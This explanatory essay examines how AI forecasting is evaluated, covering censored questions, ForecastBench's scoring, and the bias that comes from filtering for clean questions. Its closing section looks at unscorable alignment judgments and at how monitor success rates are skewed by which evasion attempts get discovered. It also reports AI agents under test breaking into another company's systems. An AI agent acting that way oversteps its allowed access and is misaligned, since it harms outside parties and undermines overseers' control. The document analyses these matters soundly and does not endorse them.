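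The rule reduces the number of questions, which the researchers say is already too small. It also limits how far ahead the forecasts can reach. If a model's training data ends in January 2026 and the evaluator scores it in October, no forecast can span more than nine months. Models sometimes have information about events from the months after their official cutoff, so Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff. With a three-month gap, the longest possible forecast is six months.

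### Weighting the answers that have arrived

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they test survival predictions, because some patients join a study late or drop out. Graf and colleagues proposed a version of the Brier score for such data in 1999, and Gerds and Schumacher developed it further in 2006. The score uses inverse probability weighting, based on the chance that the evaluator would have followed a case long enough to see its outcome.

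Let G(s) be the chance that she has followed a question for at least s years, and let q be the forecast that the event will happen within t years. The penalty is

- (1 − q)² / G(s) if the event happened after s years, with s no greater than t
- q² / G(t) if t years passed without the event
- 0 if the question is still open.

She then adds up the penalties and divides by the number of questions, including the open ones.

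For example, take 200 questions, each on whether an event will happen within three years of the question opening. Half opened three years ago and half one year ago. Each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the three years, and the forecaster correctly says 30%.

| Status today | Questions | Chance of seeing the answer by now | Weight | Penalty before weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes in the first year | 20 | 100% | 1 | 0.49 |
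| Yes in the second or third year | 20 | 50% | 2 | 0.49 |
| No after three years | 70 | 50% | 2 | 0.09 |
| Still open | 90 | – | 0 | – |

A plain average over the 110 resolved questions is 0.235. The weighted average is

(20 × 0.49 + 40 × 0.49 + 140 × 0.09) / 200 = 0.21,

which is the correct expected score, 0.3 × 0.7. The evaluator could also have got 0.21 by using only the older questions, as Paleka and colleagues recommend. Weighting lets her add the ten early answers from the newer questions, which makes the estimate a little more precise.

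The method assumes that how long a question has been open is unrelated to when its event happens, at least among questions that otherwise look alike. This is doubtful if the subject is changing quickly. Suppose the newer questions are about faster-moving technology and their events have a 60% chance, which the forecaster also predicts correctly. Her true average over all 200 questions is 0.225, but the weighted estimate is about 0.20, because the method uses the older questions to represent newer ones that they don't resemble.

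The evaluator must also have followed at least some questions for the full period. In the example, by 2029 she hasn't yet followed any of the 100 questions from 2026 for ten years, so she has no "No" answers to give extra weight to. G(10) is zero, and the formula can't be used.

### How ForecastBench treats open questions

Another approach is to score open questions against something other than the outcome. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, originally did this. Its questions for AI systems and people cover only events whose outcome nobody knows yet, which rules out the leaks that affect backtests (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

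The benchmark has dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from regularly updated statistics, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters answer each one for up to eight dates, from seven days to ten years ahead. The market questions come from sites such as Metaculus and Polymarket, and *AIA Forecaster* notes that one set had resolution dates as late as December 31, 2050.

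Under the original rule, the benchmark scored an open market question by the squared distance between the forecast and the site's crowd forecast from the day before. When the question resolved, the outcome replaced the crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues argued that this gives a good estimate because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears.

Paleka and colleagues object that the rule is circular. As with scoring against a market's last price, an AI system that copies the crowd gets a nearly perfect score while the question stays open, and a system with a more accurate forecast scores worse. If the crowd stays at 40% and the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% incurs a penalty of 0.04, while copying the crowd's forecast incurs none.

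The objection is weaker if the crowd learns. Let m be the crowd's later forecast, and suppose that on average it equals the true probability p. The expected penalty for forecasting q is then

(q − p)² + the variance of m.

The first term also appears in the expected Brier score against the real outcome, and the second is the same for every forecaster. Comparisons between forecasters are therefore correct on average, and someone who sees an event coming before the crowd does will get credit once the crowd catches up. The rule fails for anyone who knows something that the crowd won't learn before the scoring date. This is a serious drawback when questions stay open for decades, or when the aim is to test whether an AI system can beat the crowd.

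The benchmark now appears to count market questions only after they resolve. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined its public scoring code and data in August 2026. In its main human comparison, 39 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) made forecasts in July 2024 on a set that included 90 market questions. Two years later, 57 of the 90 had resolved, and Dominus reproduced the superforecasters' published market score from those 57 alone.

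The benchmark also now subtracts the market's Brier score on each question, so that forecasters who happen to get hard questions aren't at a disadvantage. It then converts the result to the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Copying the market price that the benchmark shows forecasters no longer gives a perfect score, but Dominus calculates that it would score 70.9, which matches or beats 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries. The superforecasters score 75.6.

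Dropping the open questions removes the circularity but brings back censoring, and subtracting the market's score doesn't fix that. In the 100-question example, suppose the market's probability is 40%, which is correct, and a forecaster's is 50%. On the 12 early Yes answers, her score is 0.25 against the market's 0.36, so she appears to beat it by 0.11. Once all 100 questions have resolved, she loses by 0.01. The size of this effect on ForecastBench would depend on how many of its 33 open questions from 2024 can resolve early in only one direction.

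### Forecasts that outlive the model

ForecastBench has not yet scored any AI system on a dataset question with a horizon longer than a year. The first three-year questions come due in July 2027 and the first ten-year ones in 2034. The original test covered 17 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By August 2026, more than a third of the market questions from July 2024 were still open, and the AI entry that Dominus singled out as closest to beating the market had a May 2026 date in its name. The 2034 results will show how well the models of 2024 forecast ten years ahead, which may be useful for understanding language models in general but will come too late to help anyone choose between those models.

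Rankings based on the first few questions to resolve can also be unstable. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that in March 2026 four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecaster median on a preliminary leaderboard that scores only dataset questions. By April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had fallen below it. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the comparison, but its point that the resolved questions are mostly short-range follows from the benchmark's design. New models now join the main leaderboard only after 50 days, which gives rankings some time to settle, but only short-range questions can count by then.

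In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that the gap between the two had probably closed. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the human scores came from a single round in 2024, whereas the AI systems keep improving. Even if the two are at parity on the questions that have resolved, that doesn't show how they would compare when forecasting ten years ahead.

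### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

If people who forecast well over a few months also forecast well over decades, evaluators could rely on short-range records instead of waiting for distant deadlines. Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence in past forecasts in a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, and found it difficult to learn much from them.

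Many old forecasts were too vague to judge. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The internet could have met that description in any of several decades, depending on what "wide" means. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and older in 2000, but the two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and older. Most forecasters also gave no probabilities, and the studies rarely included a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend.

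Muehlhauser found slightly more encouraging data in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament in which most forecasts were made one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were no better than chance at picking the more likely answer. Superforecasters were clearly better than chance, and about as accurate as they were 125 days before closing. This suggests that their accuracy declines slowly, but results at about a year may not hold over a decade. Questions that stay open for more than a year may also differ from those that close sooner.

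In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that looked up to 25 years ahead. They asked 13 people in 1988 and another 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers chose subjects that change slowly. Over 25 years, 5 of the 42 nuclear questions and 9 of the 40 border questions resolved Yes.

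On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other participants. They also clearly beat a forecast of no change over 10 and 25 years. On borders, specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy also declined faster on borders, where the penalty grew by about 0.005 per extra year, compared with 0.002 on nuclear weapons.

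Growing penalties don't necessarily mean declining skill. Only 1 of the 42 nuclear questions had turned out Yes after five years, so someone who knew the overall rate and forecast it for every country would have scored about 0.02. After 25 years the same method would have scored about 0.10, because more events would have had time to happen. The forecasters' penalty grew by 0.002 a year, or about 0.04 over those 20 years, which is half the increase that method would have shown.

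This is the best evidence that skill can last for decades, but it is limited. It compares specialists with non-specialists on two subjects, so it can't show whether the individuals who did best over 5 years also did best over 25. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge small samples, rushed answers (about a minute per country) and a scale so coarse that 65% of the forecasts were zero.

A single event can also determine which forecasters look skilled. The 1997 group estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. For the first 25 years, specialists gave an average of 11% and the others gave 18%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better on the 10- and 25-year forecasts, averaging 0.01 against 0.06. If one had happened before 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. For the whole century to 2097, the two groups gave similar estimates, 40% and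 42%, so knowing which group to trust would hardly change anyone's view.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The researchers found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of each risk by 2100.

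This result shows that forecasters who were accurate on short-range questions hold similar views about the distant future to those who were inaccurate, so knowing who was accurate gives no reason to prefer a high estimate of risk to a low one. It doesn't show that short-range accuracy fails to predict long-range accuracy, which nobody can yet measure.

Luck may also hide a real relationship between skill and beliefs. With only 38 questions, much of the difference between two people's scores is chance. If a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as only 0.2. The questions were also not especially good at revealing skill. Individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

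Censoring affects this tournament too. One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the question could have an answer by 2025 only if the event came early. If AI systems had still been far from gold in 2025, the forecasts of people who expected a long wait could not yet have been scored as correct.

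The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. Researchers can then compare the same people's accuracy over about three years with their accuracy over eight.

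## How keeping only clean questions biases an evaluation

Some questions drop out after people have answered them, because they take too long to resolve or their conditions are never met. Evaluators reject many more before anyone makes a forecast, because they prefer clean questions, which have a clear answer that is easy to check. If forecasters do better or worse on clean questions than on the rest, the published score is biased.

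### From 14,073 questions to 1,499

Bosse and colleagues published the instructions they gave to the AI agents in their automated pipeline, so anyone can follow the filtering. They began with 2,000 news articles and the reasoning behind revenue forecasts for 500 large American companies. One agent drafted questions from these texts and another added the criteria, which produced 14,073 questions.

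The researchers' instructions filtered out some questions at this stage. They told the first agent to suggest only questions that would resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025, using a source that would exist by the end of the year. They told the second agent that staying faithful to the original question was desirable but that quality came first. For example, they suggested replacing "Will China and Taiwan go to war?" with a question about whether either would fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. Missile fire is easier to define than war, but the new question could miss a war that began with a blockade.

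Further agents then checked every question. One rated its overall quality and another its clarity, on a scale of "bad", "meh", "good" and "great". The researchers kept only questions rated "great" on both, although "good" already meant suitable for a public forecasting tournament. They also kept only questions that a third agent was more than 95% confident an AI system could resolve. A fourth agent made a quick forecast to identify questions with near-certain answers, but there were so few that the researchers kept them.

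After they removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%. Another program sorted these into topics.

| Topic | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions by regulators and policymakers | 337 | 22% |
| American government and policy | 189 | 13% |
| The economy and financial markets | 176 | 12% |
| Diplomacy and security between countries | 168 | 11% |
| Courts and official investigations | 150 | 10% |
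| Diplomacy over the war in Gaza | 121 | 8% |
| Sport, with some politics | 97 | 6% |
| Hurricanes and other extreme weather | 84 | 6% |
| Inspection of Iran's nuclear programme | 61 | 4% |
| Space launches and their regulation | 58 | 4% |
| The COP30 climate talks | 29 | 2% |
| Elections and other votes | 29 | 2% |

Regulation, American policy and court cases account for 45% of the questions. No topic is devoted to AI, though some broader topics may include questions about it. Bosse and colleagues acknowledge that starting from news favours current affairs over science and technology. The table covers only questions that passed the filters, so it can't show how much the filters added to this skew. FutureSearch's 2026 follow-up set of 1,417 questions is also mainly about geopolitics, regulation and economics.

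The outside experts who rated 149 of these questions accepted 75.2%, called 25 (16.8%) trivial or uninteresting, and marked 12 (8.1%) as flawed. The paper gives the number accepted as 122, but this is probably a misprint for 112, which matches the percentage and brings the total to 149. Even after strict filtering, the experts did not accept about a quarter of the questions. The ratings cover only questions that passed the filters, so we can't tell from them how many good questions the filters removed.

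Bosse and colleagues primarily wanted individual questions to have clear resolution, timely resolution and uncertain answers. They treated relevance to decisions as secondary, reasoning that it depends on who is deciding. They wanted the whole set to represent the skills that real forecasting requires, but none of the checking agents had to judge whether anyone needed the answer.

### Filters on forecasting sites and markets

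Human moderators apply similar filters. In June 2026, Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* still included the 15-minute limit on staff effort, with its exception for important questions. The guidelines also recommend the "Clairvoyance Test", which they credit to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. To pass, a question must be one that someone who sees the future could resolve definitively by its criteria. "Will the US decline as a world power?" does poorly on this test, as does a question on whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its creators didn't supply.

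Metaculus recommends replacing such questions with several testable ones, such as whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050 and whether the dollar will stop being the leading reserve currency. Each answer would be informative, but a forecaster could get them all right and still misjudge American power if that power came to depend on alliances or technology.

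Other rules exclude subjects for ethical reasons. Metaculus doesn't allow questions about when a particular person will die, and usually avoids questions about harmful acts that someone might commit to win. Its *Question Approval Checklist* calls for two reviewers on controversial topics. It also advises against questions that depend on someone using particular words, because public figures under pressure often choose vague words.

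One automatically generated question shows why that advice is sensible. The question was whether a main decision of the COP30 climate conference would contain the exact phrase "phase-out of fossil fuels". Anyone can check this with a text search, but the answer would have been No even if the delegates had agreed to end fossil fuel use in different words.

On prediction markets, users' interests affect which questions appear. Paleka and colleagues note that Polymarket leans towards sport and cryptocurrency prices, while Manifold has many personal questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?" Serious questions are not rare, however. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* counts 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as bank failures and measles outbreaks, with $3.8 billion in trading.

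Evaluators often remove trivial questions by keeping only popular ones. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026), for example, selects Polymarket events by trading volume, because higher volume suggests more public interest and more informative prices. Popularity filters also discard sensible questions. In every month that Paleka and colleagues examined on Manifold, more than half of the resolved questions had fewer than 12 forecasters. Many of these questions were reasonable, and some had resolved too quickly to attract more forecasters.

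### Skews that researchers have measured

If someone writes a question from a news article about an event that has already happened, the answer will usually be Yes. Paleka and colleagues examined a dataset by Dai and colleagues that includes a question about whether someone will find a body in a trash can on one block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the dataset are overly specific in this way, though they admit that this is a subjective judgment.

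Writing questions from later news can also leave out some outcomes. Suppose a company closed in early 2025. In 2024 it would have been reasonable to ask a forecaster to predict the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But reporters write little about a company that no longer exists, so someone writing questions from later news would probably never include this one.

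To test whether such patterns reveal the answers, Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on the same dataset without any news. It answered new questions with up to about 80% accuracy. The paper's main text reports this result for yes-or-no questions, while its appendix reports it for questions with four options, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The same method reached 55% on Metaculus questions and 59% on Manifold questions, so questions that people wrote in advance revealed much less about their answers.

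Writing questions in advance can produce the opposite skew. Only 29% of the 1,499 questions generated by Bosse and colleagues resolved Yes. They noticed that many were about whether a large institution would act within three months on something it had announced. The answer was almost always No, because governments and similar bodies move slowly.

Convenient data sources cause a third skew. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a 2024 count of ForecastBench's question pool. Of 6,402 questions, 3,220 came from ACLED, a database of armed conflict and protests, and only 259 were about science and technology. All the ACLED questions followed one of two templates, asking whether the number of events of some type in a country would exceed its recent average or be more than ten times that average.

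*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) shows how easy such questions can be. Of 40 ACLED questions from an October 2025 set, 20 were about tenfold spikes. None of those resolved Yes, while five of the other 20 did. Someone who knew only these two rates could have answered 0% to the first group and 25% to the second, and averaged a Brier score of 0.094. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model that Bosse and colleagues tested, scored a worse 0.134 on their questions after extensive web research, but the difference reflects the questions rather than the model's skill.

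The count of 3,220 exaggerates ACLED's influence, because Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of market and dataset questions for each test. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the benchmark's score also gives the two types equal weight, so conflict questions can't account for more than half of it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, still listed ACLED among the sources in July 2026, alongside economic and stock market data, but didn't give each source's share. The market questions now include some from Kalshi, which wasn't an original source.

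### How large the bias can be

Let L be a forecaster's loss on a question, such as her Brier score, and let S be 1 if the question gets a score and 0 if it doesn't. Write E for an average over all the questions the evaluator cares about. The average loss on the scored questions is E[LS]/P(S = 1). By the definition of covariance, E[LS] = Cov(L, S) + E[L] × P(S = 1). Dividing by P(S = 1) and subtracting E[L] gives

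average loss on scored questions − average loss on all questions = Cov(L, S) / P(S = 1).

The covariance between being scored and loss is negative if losses tend to be lower on scored questions. Suppose 20% of questions are clean, with an average loss of 0.13, and 80% are messy, with an average loss of 0.30. An evaluator who scores only the clean questions reports 0.13, but the average over all questions is 0.2 × 0.13 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.266. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.13 − 0.2 × 0.266 = −0.0272, and dividing it by 0.2 gives −0.136, which equals 0.13 − 0.266.

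These figures are only illustrative. A loss of 0.30 is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, so only a badly overconfident forecaster would get it. Even with a loss of 0.25, the true average would be 0.226. The calculation also assumes that a very careful resolver could find the right answer to every messy question, which isn't always true.

Weak selection can matter as much as strong selection if few questions survive. Write ρ for the correlation between loss and being scored, σ for the standard deviation of the loss, and P for the share of questions scored. The bias is then

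ρσ√((1 − P)/P).

In the pipeline of Bosse and colleagues, P is about 0.107, so the square-root term in the formula is about 2.9. Their confidence interval for Gemini 3 Pro implies σ is about 0.23. If σ is similar for the discarded questions, a correlation of only −0.05 would bias the score by 0.033, more than twice the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's score and GPT-5's score of 0.149. The formula doesn't include the number of questions, so generating ten times as many and filtering them the same way would not change the bias.

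Filtering can also make forecasters look worse. The researchers told their agents to choose thresholds that would leave the answer uncertain, ideally with a forecast between 30% and 70%. A perfect forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.25 on an event with a 50% chance, but about 0.05 on one with a 5% chance. A forecaster who mostly faces routine questions would therefore score better in daily use than on this test.

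Keeping only clean questions biases a comparison of two forecasters if it changes the difference between their average losses. If messy questions raise both forecasters' average losses by the same amount, the bias cancels. Otherwise, leaving them out can change which forecaster ranks first. Suppose A's average loss is 0.13 on clean questions and 0.30 on messy ones, while B's is 0.15 and 0.28. A leads on the clean questions, but if 80% of all questions are messy, B has the lower average loss overall, at 0.254 against A's 0.266.

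### What weighting can repair

An evaluator can correct for a skew in the scored questions if recorded features, such as topic, explain it. Suppose a ministry expects half its questions to be about technology and half about regulation, but the scored set is 10% technology and 90% regulation. A model averages 0.22 on the technology questions and 0.12 on the regulation questions, so its unweighted average is 0.13. Weighting the two topics equally gives 0.17, which is a better estimate of how the model would do on the ministry's questions.

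Weighting works only if some technology questions were scored and they resemble the unscored ones. A filter that rejects every question rated below "great" for clarity leaves no scored examples of lower-rated questions, so weighting cannot correct for their absence.

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem, called verification bias. Doctors usually order a biopsy when a cheaper test is positive, and rarely when it is negative. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the test is positive for 60 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy patients. Doctors biopsy all 150 patients who test positive and a random 85 of the 850 who test negative, and find 4 more cases in the second group. The test appears to detect 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, but it detects only 60 of the actual 100, or 60%.

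Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983 that amounts to weighting. Each biopsied patient with a negative test counts as ten, so the 4 missed cases become 40 and the estimate returns to 60%. The correction assumes that doctors choose which patients with negative tests to biopsy without using any other sign of the disease. If they picked the ones who looked ill and found 20 cases, multiplying by ten would give 200 missed cases, and the test would appear to catch only 23% of cases.

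The same thing happens when someone acts on an AI system's forecasts. If a bank investigates only the accounts that its model flags as likely to be fraudulent, the frauds the model missed never enter the scored set. The bank could estimate the number of missed frauds by also investigating a random sample of the other accounts.

Selection is hardest to correct when it depends on something nobody recorded. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017, with bail decisions as one example. Only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return to court, so nobody learns what the jailed ones would have done. The judge may have noticed something that isn't in the file. Suppose released defendants fail to return 10% of the time, and jailed defendants with identical files would have failed 40% of the time. Weighting the released defendants by what is in their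 files would give an estimate of 10% for both groups.

Their remedy uses differences between judges. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge receives the same mix of defendants as a strict one, and the extra people she releases show what some of those jailed by the strict judge would have done. An evaluator could do the same with resolvers. Suppose a lenient resolver settles 95% of her questions and a strict one settles 80%, including none that the lenient one would reject. If a model averages 0.15 on the first group and 0.13 on the second, its average on the extra 15% is

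(0.95 × 0.15 − 0.80 × 0.13) / 0.15, or about 0.26.

Some of the extra loss could come from the lenient resolver's mistakes, so the evaluator would have to check a sample of her answers.

A more direct method is to score a random sample of the questions that the filters reject. Bosse and colleagues dropped about 12,600 questions. If careful people needed an hour per question, resolving a sample of 300 would take 300 hours, slightly less than resolving all 1,499 clean questions by hand. If the losses were spread as widely as before, the sample would estimate the average loss on rejected questions to within about 0.03. Some sampled questions would still have no answer, and the evaluator could only report bounds for those.

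### The case for clean questions

The case for keeping only clean questions is strong. Whoever resolves a question already knows what happened, and if the criteria are vague, they can interpret them to fit. Forecasters can do this too, as pundits do when they claim to have been right. Bosse and colleagues had an agent rate clarity by considering whether ten people looking at the same question and source would broadly agree on the outcome. Without such agreement, a forecaster's score depends partly on who resolved the question.

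Disagreement about how questions resolved also hides differences in forecasters' skill. Suppose forecaster A always gives 80% to the true answer and forecaster B always gives 60%. With perfect resolution, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.16, a lead of 0.12 for A. If the resolver gets 20% of the answers wrong, the expected scores become 0.16 and 0.20, and the lead shrinks to 0.04. An evaluator then needs roughly nine times as many questions to detect it. If the resolver gets 30% wrong, both forecasters have an expected score of 0.22.

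But precise criteria can cause the same kind of error by missing what the asker wanted to know. Someone might ask whether Congress will pass a particular bill against buying guns for people who can't legally own them. That question is easy to resolve, but the answer is No if Congress passes the same rules in another bill instead. *Best practices for question writing* lists "spurious resolutions" among the ways a technical question can fail to capture the intended uncertainty.

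Resolvers might get a precise question wrong 5% of the time, and its correct answer might differ from the answer to what the asker wanted to know 25% of the time. If the two errors are independent, the recorded answer is wrong for the asker's purposes 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.95 × 0.25 = 27.5% of the time. A looser question might have a 20% resolution error but only a 5% mismatch, which by the same calculation makes the recorded answer wrong 23% of the time. The looser question is more useful, even though its resolution error is four times as high. Evaluators can estimate resolution error by having several people resolve the same questions, but they rarely measure mismatch, so they tend to add precision even where it makes the question less relevant.

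### Whether rankings transfer

Another defence is that most people use a benchmark to choose between systems, so the ranking matters more than the scores. Paleka and colleagues grant that public benchmarks exist mainly to rank models. They also mention that ImageNet, an image recognition test, has an odd emphasis on dog breeds, yet models trained on it learned visual features that were useful elsewhere. But in 2025 they saw little evidence that good performance on forecasting benchmarks carries over to forecasting in general.

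Bosse and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring. Newer and larger models did better on their questions, as one would expect if the questions measure something general, and Gemini 3 Pro came first in all 10,000 random resamplings of the question set. But every resampling drew on the same filtered questions, so we can't tell whether the models would rank in the same order on the rejected ones.

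FutureSearch found that the ranking of models can change even on the same set of questions. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came first when AI agents did their own research, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first when they all received the same evidence. Someone choosing a model to advise on a messy decision would need to know which of these conditions was closer to her own situation.

Clean questions also reward close attention to the criteria, a skill that messy questions don't require. FutureSearch reports that agents sometimes "catastrophize" when a question covers a range of outcomes. They think about the most dramatic outcome and forget that a much milder one would be enough for a Yes. An agent that learned to read the criteria closely would improve its score without understanding the world any better. That skill is valuable to a trader but much less so to a minister who wants to know how bad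 a crisis will be.

### Training on resolved questions

Filtering matters more when developers use resolved questions to train models as well as test them, because a model can learn the patterns that filtering creates. The models that Bosse and colleagues tested gave average forecasts between 37% and 42%, although only 29% of the questions resolved Yes. If a model's forecasts are too high by c on average, subtracting c from every forecast lowers its average Brier score by at least c². For an excess of 8 to 13 percentage points, the gain is about 0.006 to 0.017. The top of that range exceeds the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, and a model could achieve it just by learning that questions of this kind mostly resolve No. Lowering its forecasts in the same way would worsen its score on questions written from news reports.

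This makes improvements from training harder to interpret. The model that Turtel and colleagues trained on resolved events improved its Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 on Metaculus questions. About 30% of binary questions on Metaculus resolve Yes. If that was true of the test questions, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the model could have made about half of its improvement by learning the base rate. The rest required it to tell likely events from unlikely ones. But Metaculus moderators had screened the test questions too, so the result is evidence only about clean questions.

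Later studies test transfer in a limited way. *Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) trained a forecaster on material from before March 2026 and tested it on ForecastBench questions from May, including some from five data sources that the researchers treated as unfamiliar to the model. It also used FutureX, which collects questions from many websites. These tests can show whether skill carries over from one source to another, but both benchmarks consist of questions with checkable answers. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* drew its training and validation questions from ForecastBench alone, half from each of the benchmark's two question types.

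Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model trained on who won an election can use that result to answer a later training question about who won the party's primary, without forecasting. Developers can prevent this by sorting the questions by date, but then the model has always been trained on events just before the one it is predicting, so it is trained only on short-range forecasts.

A better test of transfer would give the original model and the trained one the same messy problems, such as which of two strategies a company should follow. Experts could then compare the answers without knowing which model wrote each one. This test would rely on opinions instead of outcomes, so it would have the weaknesses of judges that made outcome-based evaluation attractive, but it would include the kind of question that the filters remove.

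## Which judgments about AI alignment go unscored

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Before a company releases a model, it has to judge how likely the model is to act against those intentions and how much harm that could do. Companies publish many of these judgments in documents called system cards. The judgments are predictions, but hardly any would pass the filters evaluators apply to forecasting questions.

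### Five judgments and how each one drops out

Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "is low". Nobody can score this verdict because it has neither a probability nor a deadline. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the card for two earlier models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, from "low" to "very low" because the summary didn't match a later section, but readers couldn't have determined from events which label was wrong.

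Stating the risk as a probability, instead of as "low" or "very low", would make the verdict scorable, but scoring it would take a long time. Suppose "low" means a 1% chance of catastrophe per model per year, and "very low" means 0.1%. If 1% were correct, an evaluator would have to follow about 300 independent models for a year each to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one catastrophe. Models from one company share training methods, so they are far from independent.

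"This safeguard would hold if a model tried to evade it" is a conditional forecast. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) similarly states that catastrophic harm from "unknown pervasive misalignment" is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". An evaluator can't tell whether the second claim's condition was ever met, because the claim is about bad goals that nobody has noticed.

The attempts that are discovered are a biased sample. If a monitor stops 70 of 100 attempts and people later discover only 5 of the other 30, its recorded success rate is 93% instead of 70%.

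The claim "This training method will still work on much stronger systems" can't resolve until those systems exist. By then the developer may have replaced the method, in which case the question would be annulled. Results on present models are a doubtful substitute, since nobody yet knows how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy. Anthropic's Risk Report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

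OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons for urgently strengthening the company's safeguards: an incident at another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence about the hacking abilities of Astra, a model OpenAI had not yet released. The claim that there would have been a serious incident without the pause is counterfactual. If the following months are quiet, supporters can credit the pause and critics can answer that nothing would have happened anyway. If there is an incident, supporters can say that it would have been worse without the pause.

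A judgment such as "this research direction is sound" rarely becomes a question that can be scored. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) count choosing between research directions among the "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" they discuss in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). These tasks lack clear evaluation criteria, and human judgment on them is systematically flawed. An evaluator could use citations as a proxy for soundness, but citations measure popularity. Later results wouldn't settle whether a direction was sound either, because a poor direction can produce a useful result by luck and a good one can fail.

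Companies can also word a judgment so that no outcome could contradict it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The statement described what OpenAI knew, so it was true whether or not Astra had those capabilities.

On September 1, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the company's Critical threshold, which requires a model to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. A forecaster who had given that conclusion a 60% chance would have a Brier score of 0.16. The answer came in 25 days because testers can demonstrate a capability by getting the model to use it. They have no comparable way to show that a model will never misuse a capability.

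### Why "safe" is so hard to confirm

Years without an incident do little to confirm a verdict that a model is safe, even though a single incident can refute it. For example, a model might be equally likely to be dangerous, with a 10% chance of a visible incident each year, or safe, with a 0.1% chance. One incident would raise the probability that it is dangerous from 50% to 99%. One year without an incident would lower it only to 47%, and ten such years would still leave it at 26%.

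The calculation assumes the model stays the same, but companies keep releasing more capable ones. Zvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on his blog about AI, that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the true risk keeps rising until it materialises. If so, a clean record for last year's models is only weak evidence that this year's are safe.

With no deadline, a question on whether a model will ever prove dangerous can resolve Yes but never No, and Metaculus annuls questions that are one-sided in this way. With a deadline, the question can resolve No, but that would mean only that nobody reported an incident in time.

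One outcome did occur in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one that OpenAI has since deactivated. The break-in clearly showed that OpenAI's test environments were not secure. If two people had been asked in June how likely it was that an OpenAI model would break into another company's systems during a test by the end of July, one who answered 2% would have a Brier score of 0.96, and one who answered 20% would have 0.64.

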